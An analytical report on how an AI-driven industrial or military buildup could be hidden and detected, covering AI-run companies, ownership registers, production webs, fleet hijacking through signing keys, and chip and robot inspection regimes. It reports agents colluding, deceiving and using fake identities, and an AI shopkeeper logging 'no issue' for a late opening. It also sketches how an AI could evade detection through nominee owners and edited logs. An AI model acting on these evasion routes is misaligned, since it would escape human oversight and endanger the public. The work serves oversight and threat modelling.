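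Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought the danger did not depend on Bayern's loophole. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that software can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of company in most countries, whoever the members are. He expected criminals to be among the first to benefit, because an algorithm can trade through a company without revealing what it is. He also doubted that any government could stop this alone, since a company can move its registration to a more permissive place, and governments mostly can't tell who controls the companies they register.

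LoPucki's point matters more here than Bayern's, because an AI system preparing a buildup would attract attention by using an untested legal form. An ordinary company with a real but uninterested owner would serve it better, and such companies are already legal.

In practice, no jurisdiction clearly allows a company with no human or corporate members. Several American states recognise firms governed by blockchain software, but that software enforces rules that people have agreed. Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, may go further. Its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there now because of the "human touches" in the rules, Government Technology reported. In July 2026 she and John Nay, head of the legal software company Norm Ai, proposed a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC),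 in Fortune (2026). A 2023 paper in Science that Nay co-wrote, cited in *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), argued that several states' laws do not clearly stop an AI from running a company.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would allow AICs, which are companies managed by an AI agent, only in a supervised 30-month trial. An AIC could own property, take on debts and go to court, but it would still need one member responsible for keeping it adequately funded. Applicants would have to open all relevant records to audit and be able to shut the agent down. According to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November 2026.

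The draft would lengthen the ownership chain. The applicant, which becomes the AIC's sole member, must be an "entity", and the draft's definition excludes individuals, so Ruth Hale would have to own an AIC through another company. The application form must cover the criminal records of the applicant's key personnel but need not name the applicant's owners, though the supervising committee could ask who they are.

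Critics have concentrated on liability. The law professor Christopher Bruner told WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm such companies might do, but Lawrence Cunningham of the University of Delaware thought the state would be irresponsible to ignore the idea. The proposal has a clear advantage for detecting a buildup, because an AIC must tell everyone it deals with that it is a supervised test entity, according to The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*. Its registration would therefore show that an AI gives the orders. Ordinary companies don't have to disclose this, so a builder with something to hide would register an LLC instead.

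### What ownership registers record

The United States nearly had a register that covered ordinary LLCs. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, more than 32 million companies would have had to tell the Treasury which people owned at least 25 per cent of them or exercised "substantial control". In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement now covers only foreign companies that register to do business there. If Hale Robotics were formed in the United States, it would not have to tell the federal government about Ruth Hale.

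The European Union has kept its registers of beneficial owners but restricted access to them. A 2018 directive told member states to open them to the public, and in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down that general right of access. Under rules adopted in 2024, journalists, campaigners and others can apply if they show a legitimate interest. A regulation that applies from July 2027 sets a common ownership threshold of 25 per cent. A company that can't identify any beneficial owner must say so and name its senior managers instead.

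Britain's register is open to anyone, so outsiders have been able to check it. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, including one not yet born, and five people listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them. Britain has since begun requiring directors and owners to prove their identity. A separate British register covers foreign companies that own property. Researchers at the London School of Economics and Warwick University found in 2023 that essential information about the owners was missing or closed to the public for 71 per cent of the properties.

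Setting up a company under a false name has also been easy. For the book *Global Shell Games* (2014), three political scientists posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. An AI agent can write such emails equally well. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, reported in 2026 that AI agents had used fake identities.

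Better checks would catch invented babies and shell companies like those that shipped drone engines to Russia declared as refrigeration units, but not Hale Robotics, whose entries are true. American and European rules cover who controls a company as well as who owns it, but only a human being can be named. An honest owner would have nowhere to report that an AI system was in control. A register could require companies to state which system makes the decisions, who supplies it and who can switch it off. Even that would not reveal an outsider who had taken over the robots remotely.

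Company registers remain useful for linking companies. If the person behind a motor importer also owned a firm that bought explosives, an investigator with a good register could find the link in minutes. An AI system could avoid this by finding a different person to be listed for each company.

### Firms that trade mainly with one another

The scenarios so far have involved a hidden builder with a plan. In 2021 Andrew Critch, whose scenarios with Jacob Tsimerman appeared earlier, described how companies could slip out of human control without such a plan. In his online forum essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, he imagines AI tools that can replace a company's managers. Firms that adopt them make decisions faster and win business from those that don't. Automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing become one another's best customers and suppliers, forming what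 Critch calls a production web.

Shareholders are content because their shares rise. Directors can no longer follow the business, but a company that slowed down to explain itself would lose to its rivals. Governments see great benefits and can't tell which firms are doing harm. In Critch's ending, the web uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, though none of the AI systems has set out to hurt anyone.

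*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, generalises the argument. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, voters, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, the pressure to serve people weakens. People's loss of influence in one area can also reduce their influence in another. A government that raises most of its taxes from automated firms, for example, has less reason to listen to citizens who want those firms inspected.

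Paul Christiano objected that Critch's story needs AI systems that already fail their owners. A system that truly served its shareholders would warn them that they were losing control and do what they asked. This objection is strong against the story's ending but weaker against its middle, where nobody has been harmed yet and shareholders, like Ruth Hale, are happy not to ask.

There is a little evidence on whether people notice how well AI agents trade for them. In April 2026 Anthropic ran an office marketplace in which Claude bought and sold real goods for 69 employees. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, the agents made 186 deals worth about $4,000. Some versions of the marketplace did much better for their users than others, but the participants couldn't tell. In Andon Labs' simulated vending market, some agents colluded and deceived. The stakes were small, but a shareholder in a production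 web would be further from the bargaining than these employees were.

A production web would undermine one sign of a hidden buildup. Critch and Tsimerman's private robot fleets could be detected because they grew beyond what outside customers wanted. In a web, every fleet has customers. A steel mill sells to a machine maker, which sells to a mine, which sells ore to the mill, and all three can double their orders with genuine invoices while no human wants more of anything. An analyst could instead track the share of output that reaches human buyers, but in Binder's model that share also falls in a harmless boom.

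Someone building weapons through a network of AI-run firms would still have to buy explosives. The purchase would be as unusual as it is now, but fewer people would be in a position to notice that.

### Fuller records

Automated firms may also be easier to investigate than human ones. A human manager can decide to divert steel without leaving a record, while an AI agent usually works in text that can be stored. Delaware's draft counts everything an agent receives or produces as a record. Andon Labs could reconstruct from conversation logs that Luna had written an attendance policy and lost track of it, which would be harder to establish about a human.

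The first problem in monitoring an AI-run firm is the amount of text its agents produce. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says its staff could check almost every customer conversation by hand, but not the agents' reasoning and messages to one another, so the company used other AI systems to monitor those. If a firm's agents produced a million words a day, reading them all would take about eight people working full time. Much of that text would be worthless, like the messages about "eternal transcendence" that Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive sometimes exchanged through the night.

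The summaries that an agent writes for its owner are easier to read but less reliable. Luna formally recorded only six of the worker's 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder. In July, running on a newer model, it logged "no issue" when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna had no motive to mislead anyone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's blog, says that most decisions happen without human input and that difficult ones go to "the Board", but Luna wrote that post too.

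Access to records may be the larger obstacle. Many of the records AICs submit to Delaware would be exempt from its freedom of information law, so state officials could read them but journalists mostly could not. An ordinary company keeps its logs private until a court or regulator demands them, and an investigator needs grounds for suspicion first.

An AI system could edit its own logs, so the most valuable copy is one it can't reach. Many firms rent their AI from a developer whose servers process every request, and that developer could keep its own record and hand it over under a court order. But a firm that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines holds the only copy of the logs.

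## Security tests: who can command civilian machines

Suppose Hale Robotics is an honest firm that has sold 20,000 robots to warehouses and can explain every motor it bought. An outsider breaks into the system that sends the robots their software and overnight controls the whole fleet, without having built, bought or hidden anything.

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, RAND researchers Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots, including self-driving vehicles and drones, could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. They fear that AGI could find a way into such machines and then direct them. They leave out robots that a hostile state builds for its own army. The table condenses their list of threats.

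| Who takes control | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalking leaders and their families | A continuing campaign | Insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare |
| Organised group | Stalking rival groups | A series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| One person | Stalking, extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

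The list ranks harms by severity and gives no probabilities. In the worst example, robots and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while self-driving vehicles block the roads. About a million people live or work nearby. Repairs could be slow if robots had taken over the work and few people still knew how to do it. The attackers would need a lot of explosives, so they would leave the sign that has been hardest to disguise in other cases, but they could block the roads without explosives.

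Vermeer and colleagues want makers to design robots that fail safely and to protect them against tampering. They also want makers to be subject to liability, standards and some bans. Some of their nine example policies would keep AGI out of the software that controls a robot, forbid wireless reception except from authorised sources, and allow updates only while the robot is plugged into an authorised charging station. Others would limit a robot's speed and grip, or require it to obey keep-out signals and a remote shutdown command.

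These policies partly conflict. A robot that must receive keep-out signals and shutdown commands has more radio channels for an intruder to misuse. Updating by cable would make it harder to hijack a robot while it is working, but the robot would still accept a harmful update from its maker.

They also concede that few, if any, restrictions on combinations of abilities would come without economic cost, since the mobility and skilled hands that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. Inspecting millions of robots would be difficult. They would still ban civilian sales of armed, general-purpose robots that run AGI. Their paper is an argument about future machines, and the evidence on who can access machines today comes from equipment already in service.

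### An electric bus in a disused mine

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, drove two electric buses into a disused mine, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This connection gave access to the battery and power supply controls, so in theory Yutong could stop a bus. The VDL bus could not receive updates this way. Neither bus had cameras connected to the internet.

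Ruter did not find that Yutong had ever tried to stop a bus, and nobody could have driven one remotely. The test also did not show that Chinese buses are less secure than others, because it compared a new model with an older one that lacked the feature. Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* reports that Jeppe Gaard of Movia, which runs bus services around Copenhagen, said any electric bus with online software could in principle be deactivated remotely. According to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), Ruter noted that the access was less carefully hidden than a deliberate backdoor would be.

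Yutong replied that it updates buses only with the operator's approval and that the updates do not affect vehicle control, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. That could be true even if the connection reaches the battery controls, because a company can have access that it never uses. Yutong also claimed that remote intervention is technically impossible, which contradicts Ruter's finding. British officials also judged a remote shutdown technically possible but found no evidence of one, according to DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi* (in Turkish).

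Movia commissioned a wider review from the consultancy EY, which in September 2026 found real but manageable risks and no evidence that Asian makers had lower standards than others, according to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026) (in Swedish). Yutong now cites the review in its defence. But EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) reports that EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test the buses. The review is therefore poor evidence about what a particular bus would do if its maker sent a hostile command, though it is good evidence about the makers' procedures.

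Ruter's solution depends on the bus having only one route from outside to its critical functions, which lets Ruter put a firewall there and hold back each update for inspection. Ruter expects this to become harder as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy. In some cars, breaking into the entertainment system is already enough to interfere with driver assistance, according to research described in *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* (Laskov, 2026).

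### Radios in solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Makers build in remote access for maintenance, and electricity companies usually install a firewall to block direct connections from the maker. In May 2025 a Reuters story, which TechCentral reprinted, reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries. These devices could bypass the firewall. The story relied on two unnamed people, who did not name the makers or say how many devices the experts had found.

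The US Department of Energy's laboratories then inspected about 30 inverters. Two had communications that differed from their documents, but the department judged both differences harmless and unintentional, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). Such differences can arise because documents often list only the functions that the maker has activated.

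This finding considerably weakens the 2025 story, but 30 is a small sample. If one inverter in 50 had a hidden radio, a random sample of 30 would contain none 55 per cent of the time. One in 50 might be enough to do harm. Experts told Reuters that controlling 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe, and an industry group estimates that over 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity depends on Chinese-made inverters. Two per cent of that is about 4 gigawatts. Inspectors would be more likely to find a radio if they picked suspicious models instead of a random sample, but the radios might be in models they didn't pick.

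A hostile manufacturer might not need a hidden radio to control its inverters. Világgazdaság's *Távolról is belenyúlhatnak a napelemek működésébe* (2026) (in Hungarian) explains that manufacturers can usually monitor and adjust inverters through their own cloud services. An inspector could therefore confirm that every component matched its documents and still not know whether the manufacturer could switch off a million inverters at once. Bastille, a security company, repeats a claim by three unnamed people that China remotely shut down commercial inverters in the United States and other countries in November 2024. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, and even if true, it would not show whether hidden devices were involved.

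In Poland, trains made by Newag began to break down after visits to a competitor's workshops. Hackers who helped a railway company said the trains had undocumented remote access and software that could simulate faults, according to Money.bg's *Yutong, които продават автобуси и в България, могат да блокират дистанционно возилата* (in Bulgarian). Newag denies wrongdoing. If the hackers are right, Newag kept control of trains it had sold, and the railway found out only because they broke down.

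### Weaknesses in commercial robots

Robots have had similar flaws. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a weakness in several Unitree robots, including robot dogs and humanoids. An intruder nearby could take full control of one robot and use it to take over others within radio range. Because different models share software, a single weakness can affect much of a company's product line.

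It did not show that anyone could seize a whole fleet from another continent, because the takeover had to pass from one robot to the next at short range. It also did not show that a hijacker could get useful work out of the robots, since humanoids cannot do most jobs unsupervised even for their owners.

### What would reveal a change of control

Analysts who look for hidden industry would not notice a takeover of civilian machines. The number of robots would still match the forecast, satellite images and customs records would not change, and the ownership register would still be correct. In an AI-run firm, the takeover might not even require a break-in, because the AI might already send the machines' software updates.

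Makers commonly sign each software update with a secret number called a signing key, and the machines reject any update without a valid signature. Whoever can use the key can therefore change what every machine does. A regulator could ask who holds the key and how many people must approve its use. It could also require a second key, held by the fleet's owner or an independent auditor, so that a thief or an AI system with only the maker's key could not update the machines.

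Auditors could also check the updates themselves. If a maker published a fingerprint of each update, a short code that changes whenever the software does, owners could compare it with the fingerprint of the software running in their robots. A mismatch would be a sign of tampering. This is one of the few checks that growth does not make much harder, because a million identical robots run the same program and one audit covers them all.

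The comparison proves only that a robot is running the published software. Auditors can read ordinary code, but a robot's controller may be a neural network of billions of numbers, which they would have to test instead. The network might behave well until a certain date or place triggered different behaviour. A compromised robot could also report a false fingerprint, so a separate tamper-resistant chip would have to do the reporting.

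Holding updates back for inspection also carries a risk, because known flaws stay open in the meantime. In 2026 the US communications regulator put certain foreign-made inverters on its list of equipment that poses a security risk, but a waiver lets makers keep updating models it had already approved, according to Troutman (2026). The waiver allows flaws to be repaired, but it also keeps open the channel that a hostile maker would use.

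A local override lets an owner cut a machine's connection or switch it off on the spot. EY suggested that bus operators should be able to disable functions, for example by removing the SIM card. Money.bg reports that this is not always possible, because it can affect other systems. Cutting the connection also won't stop a robot that already has harmful software and enough computing power to act alone. Someone on site then has to switch it off, which is a problem in a factory without staff.

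Buying from several suppliers limits how much one intruder can seize. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its updates in a given year. A country with one supplier has a 5 per cent chance of losing its whole fleet. With four equal and independent suppliers, the chance of losing at least a quarter rises to about 19 per cent, but the chance of losing half or more is only 1.4 per cent. The suppliers may not be independent, though. Ruter's experts found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong shared with other companies, so buses from different manufacturers could have had the same weaknesses. The platform's provider has since fixed them.

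Avoiding a dominant supplier costs money. In 2025 Movia estimated that buying European rather than Chinese electric buses would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year (roughly $2 to $4 million), according to The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*. The EU no longer lets certain EU-funded solar, wind and storage projects use inverters from high-risk suppliers, including Chinese firms. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects this to reduce solar and storage installations by 3 per cent between 2027 and 2030, according to pv magazine's *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026). Both effects are modest, but a country would pay more to avoid the leading maker of humanoid robots if that maker were years ahead of its rivals.

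### What a hijacker could do with the machines

Stopping a machine is much easier than using it as a weapon, and the bus and inverter findings concern only stopping. Switching off buses and solar power on the first day of a war would help an attacker, but the attacker would still need an army. Acting would also reveal the attacker, and owners would start unplugging machines within hours.

Most civilian machines would be poorly suited to combat. They carry no weapons, many need charging several times a day, and their owners control the chargers. If 2 per cent of a hijacked fleet broke down each week and nobody repaired them, only about a third would still work after a year. An intruder who controlled forklifts, harvesters and floor cleaners would also need different software for each, though a capable AI system could perhaps write it.

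General-purpose robots would remove several of these limits. A robot with good hands can plug itself in, repair another robot and pick up a weapon made for people. Vermeer and colleagues single out the combination of mobility, dexterity and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model, because a robot with all three could keep working after its owner had cut the connection. If a country had 80 million such robots and one maker had supplied 30 per cent of them, whoever held that maker's signing key could command 24 million robots. There might be no more warning than the time it takes to install an update.

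The robots would still be unarmed, and buying or stealing weapons for even a small share of them might be noticeable. But even without weapons, that many robots could block roads and occupy power stations. Their owners might also hesitate to switch them off if the same robots ran the water supply.

Governments could measure this danger before any hijacking by calculating the largest number of general-purpose robots that a single key can command. Makers' sales figures would give a first estimate, and auditors could check which brands share an update system. Vermeer and colleagues argue that standards are easiest to set now, before designs and habits become fixed.

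## Inspection practice: separating weapons work from civilian industry

Few companies would show outsiders their update systems or sales ledgers unless a law or treaty required them to. Governments have tried several times to agree on treaties covering civilian industries that could support a war, and one of the first attempts concerned airliners.

### Airliners at the Disarmament Conference

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, five years after Allied inspectors had left Germany's factories. Many delegates wanted to abolish bombers, but the French worried that if every country scrapped its bombers and kept its airliners, the country with the most airliners might be best able to bomb cities. The Treaty of Versailles had denied Germany an air force, but its airline, Lufthansa, was one of the largest in Europe.

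The French delegate André Tardieu proposed putting heavy bombers at the disposal of the League of Nations and large civil aircraft under international control. No single government would then command the airliners, so nobody would have to judge what they were for. A British draft treaty of March 1933 made the abolition of military aircraft depend on finding an effective way to supervise civil ones. Until then, the largest powers could each have kept up to 500 military aircraft.

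Nobody found a form of supervision that the main powers would accept. The Americans saw no reason to give an international body power over airlines that flew mostly at home. Britain wanted its own airline for routes to the empire, and wanted to keep bombing rebels in remote territories. Germany wanted the same right to arms as its neighbours and had little to gain from giving up control of Lufthansa. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the talks faded out in 1934.

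The French worry that airliners could be converted into bombers was reasonable in 1932 but soon became less pressing. Germany's air force used Ju 52 airliners as bombers at the start of the Spanish Civil War, then replaced most of them with purpose-built He 111s during 1937. As bombers became faster and more specialised, converted airliners became poorer substitutes. General-purpose robots may be developing in the opposite direction, with civilian models becoming better substitutes for military ones.

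### Declaring and visiting chemical plants

The most complete inspection system now working covers the chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and almost every state has joined. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention allows toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes as long as the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so inspectors must compare the amount of a chemical with the legitimate need for it, as an analyst counting robots would have to do for robots.

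Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, make it easier to separate weapons work from civilian industry. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now used to make plastics. Governments must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to weapons work.

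Each government declares its plants every year. The OPCW chooses Schedule 2 plants mainly by risk and picks most others by a lottery weighted by region and by what it knows about each plant. Most plants get five days' notice of a visit that lasts about a day. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and check for Schedule 1 chemicals.

Under a procedure called managed access, a firm can protect its secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers and putting papers away. Inspectors can set their instruments to report only whether a listed chemical is present. For anything it hides, the firm must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. This partly solves the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe blame for the failure of other treaties, because a chemical test only has to settle a narrow question, but no equivalent test would show whether a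 robot was for war.

The table uses rounded OPCW figures for the late 2010s, when the organisation carried out 241 industry inspections a year. The pandemic then cut the number sharply for a time.

| Type of plant | Plants open to inspection | Visits a year | Average time between visits | If plants double and visits don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | about 25 | 11 | 2 years | 5 years |
| Schedule 2 | about 200 | 42 | 5 years | 10 years |
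| Schedule 3 | about 400 | 19 | 21 years | 42 years |
| Other organic chemicals | about 4,300 | 169 | 25 years | 51 years |
| All | about 4,900 | 241 | 20 years | 41 years |

A cheat who used a plant in the largest group for one year would have about a 4 per cent chance of an inspection, or 2 per cent if the number of plants doubled. With five days' notice, the cheat might also have time to clean up.

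Hiring more inspectors would not fully solve this. The convention limits visits to Schedule 3 and other organic plants in any one country to three plus 5 per cent of the number of plants, or 20, whichever is lower, each year. A country reaches the limit of 20 at 340 plants. If it has 1,000, inspectors can visit each one about once in 50 years, and if it has 2,000, once in a century. The limit spreads the burden between countries, but the share of plants inspected would fall fastest if a boom were concentrated in one large country.

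The one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals works much better in a boom because it stays fixed however large the chemical industry becomes. A treaty on drones or robots could similarly limit the parts that civilians never buy, such as small warheads, but not airframes.

Lists also have gaps. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents, but Schedule 1 did not include them until 2020, two years after the poisonings in the English city of Salisbury. Using the agents as weapons was already illegal, but before 2020 plants did not have to declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals.

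No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. The inspections may have deterred cheating at declared plants, or any cheating may have happened elsewhere. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. They based this on studying attacks, not on inspecting civilian factories. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

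### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Negotiators began work on a verification protocol in 1995, and by 2001 they had a draft that provided for declarations, randomly chosen visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence work and companies' trade secrets.

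The first American objection had some merit. The same fermenter can grow vaccine strains or anthrax, and a tiny culture can grow into a dangerous quantity within days. A limit based on tonnes, which works for sarin, would do little to control biological agents. Visits might still have made cheating harder, and the rejection left inspectors with no routine access.

Iraq's plant at Al Hakam shows how inspectors with broad access can expose weapons work presented as civilian industry. Iraq said the plant made animal feed. United Nations inspectors, who had sweeping powers after the 1991 Gulf War, visited for years without proving otherwise. They then traced Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories culture bacteria. Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes in 1988, supposedly for hospitals, which used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq admitted to a weapons programme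 in 1995, and the inspectors had the plant demolished in 1996.

The order was about two centuries' supply for hospitals. Even if hospital demand had doubled three times, the order would still have been about 25 years' supply, so a medical boom would not have explained it. A surplus of robots equal to a tenth of the legitimate stock would be far easier to explain away.

### Counting chips

Proposals for verifying AI agreements start with computer chips, because the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of them. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart surveyed the options in 2025 and found that many of the best technical methods don't exist yet, but that physical access, such as inspecting data centres, can often substitute for them.

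Some proposals would build the checks into the hardware. A tamper-resistant unit on or beside each chip could record what kind of work the chip does, limit how many chips can work together, or stop the chip if it lacks a valid licence. These controls are weakest for military use. An army would not want chips that a rival could switch off, and exempting military chips would create a large stock that nobody monitored. A state could also dismantle its own chips in a well-equipped laboratory to look for ways around the controls. Inspectors could not tell from a record of computation whether the resulting program moved pallets or artillery shells.

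The most detailed plan combining chip controls with limits on industry is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. In its scenario, the United States and China agree on Plan A, a deal to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

Under the deal, both countries declare their AI chips and let in each other's auditors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains that only a few factories can make such chips, and that most existing chips sit in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide. The team estimates that sales records and inspections could locate 98.5 per cent of the chips. Auditors would monitor the chips in licensed data centres, using equipment that would take one or two years to develop.

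In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish the activity logs of the data centres where they train AI, so that rivals and foreign governments can read them as the work happens. He prefers this to monthly visits by auditors, because a company could misbehave between visits or talk an auditor into accepting something dangerous. But data centres that serve customers would stay private, and an AI system running a secret weapons plant would look like any other customer.

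### Capping robots

In the scenario, AI progress pauses in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts, while companies keep making more AI copies and robots. A buildup would be easiest to hide under these conditions, because a long boom would come before any superintelligence. Kokotajlo had earlier argued that AI might take over before a boom started.

The scenario's governments limit the boom for other reasons. Astral Codex Ten notes that if the United States grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and America could crush its rival. So the governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which all parties monitor much as they monitor data centres. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review that quotes the scenario's terms, they also cap the growth of robot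 and computing production at fourfold a year. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips. Firms trade permits at around $200,000 per robot.

The zones would make detection easier because an inspector who found a large robot factory outside one would not need to work out what it was for. Its location would already break the rules. The French proposal for airliners also avoided the need to judge purpose, by changing who controlled the aircraft. Inside the zones, foreign monitors would still have to judge what the factories were for and notice any robots or materials diverted from the declared work.

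The cap would make the baseline predictable. Without one, an analyst might not know whether to expect 35 million legitimate robots or 80 million. If she could infer from high permit prices that firms had reached the cap, she would know to expect 80 million. She would still have to count the actual robots. If her count had a standard error of 2 per cent, a hidden force of up to about 3.2 million could escape notice, compared with 8 million at 5 per cent.

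A cap that let robot production quadruple every year would hold the baseline down much less. Production would double every six months, which is faster than output grows in most of Binder's models. If the cap on the total number of robots also rose fourfold, the United States could have 320 million in 2033, and at the same 2 per cent error nearly 13 million more could go unnoticed. The cap would still slow the boom, but an agreement designed mainly for detection would set it much lower.

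Expensive permits would also encourage smuggling. Someone who built a $30,000 robot without a permit would save the $200,000 charge, so most illegal robot factories would probably belong to people evading it. Inspectors could close them all without asking why they existed, but they would find it harder to notice the rare one being used to prepare for war.

### Objections and replies

The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. Chinese factories installed about nine times as many industrial robots as American factories did in 2024. Allocating robots by population would cut into China's lead, while allocating them by existing numbers would preserve it. Governments would also have to define a robot, and as with the Schedule 1 list, a builder could design something just outside the definition. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main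 deal for a year or two. That would make agreement easier, but inspectors would start with a larger stock of uncounted robots.

The direct cost of verification looks small. The episode summary on 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that verification would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The greater cost is slower growth. Astral Codex Ten replies that the economy would grow faster under Plan A's slowdown than the plan's critics expect it to grow without one. The scenario has the American economy growing by more than 80 per cent a year from 2033, though the reviewer thinks 30 to 60 per cent more likely. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also finds the projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much lower growth. He quotes Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who doubts that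 AI could soon manage without people, calling the whole scenario implausible. If Lee is right, the cap would delay useful machines for little benefit.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China's government is good at building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of work linked to its military. Plan A relies on threats to deal with distrust. New data centres would either have kill switches controlled by the rival or stand in third countries where the rival could seize them. The interviewer on 80,000 Hours objected that a country might tolerate cheating to avoid losing its own computing in retaliation. Kokotajlo replied that the loss should be large, so that governments would use the threat only against something worse and settle smaller disputes by ordinary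 diplomacy. A slow buildup of robots might never seem serious enough on any one day to justify using the threat.

The team modelled a covert Chinese project that used smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station, and concluded that it would be so small that it would fall far behind the open projects. It estimated that the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive AI system. The team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about this and remain substantially uncertain. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, a commenter objected that someone might discover a far more efficient way of training AI, which would make the hidden chips much more dangerous.

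Running a secret factory would take fewer hidden chips than building a secret superintelligence. Binder estimates that one server could replace about 130 workers. At that rate, a thousand servers could do the work of 130,000 people, three times the workforce of Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run. The servers would draw about 12 megawatts, which a large factory could explain as its own use. Chip inspections could therefore succeed at their main purpose, preventing a secret superintelligence, and still miss an industrial buildup.

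The team expects the leading AI companies to oppose Plan A and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the team also worries that the deal would not last, and compares it with the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after about thirty years. If Plan A collapsed in the late 2030s, each side could own billions of robots that it had built legally. The reviewer doubts that the provisions for bombing the robots or making them self-destruct would be reliable. A self-destruct command would also give whoever stole it power over every robot in the country.
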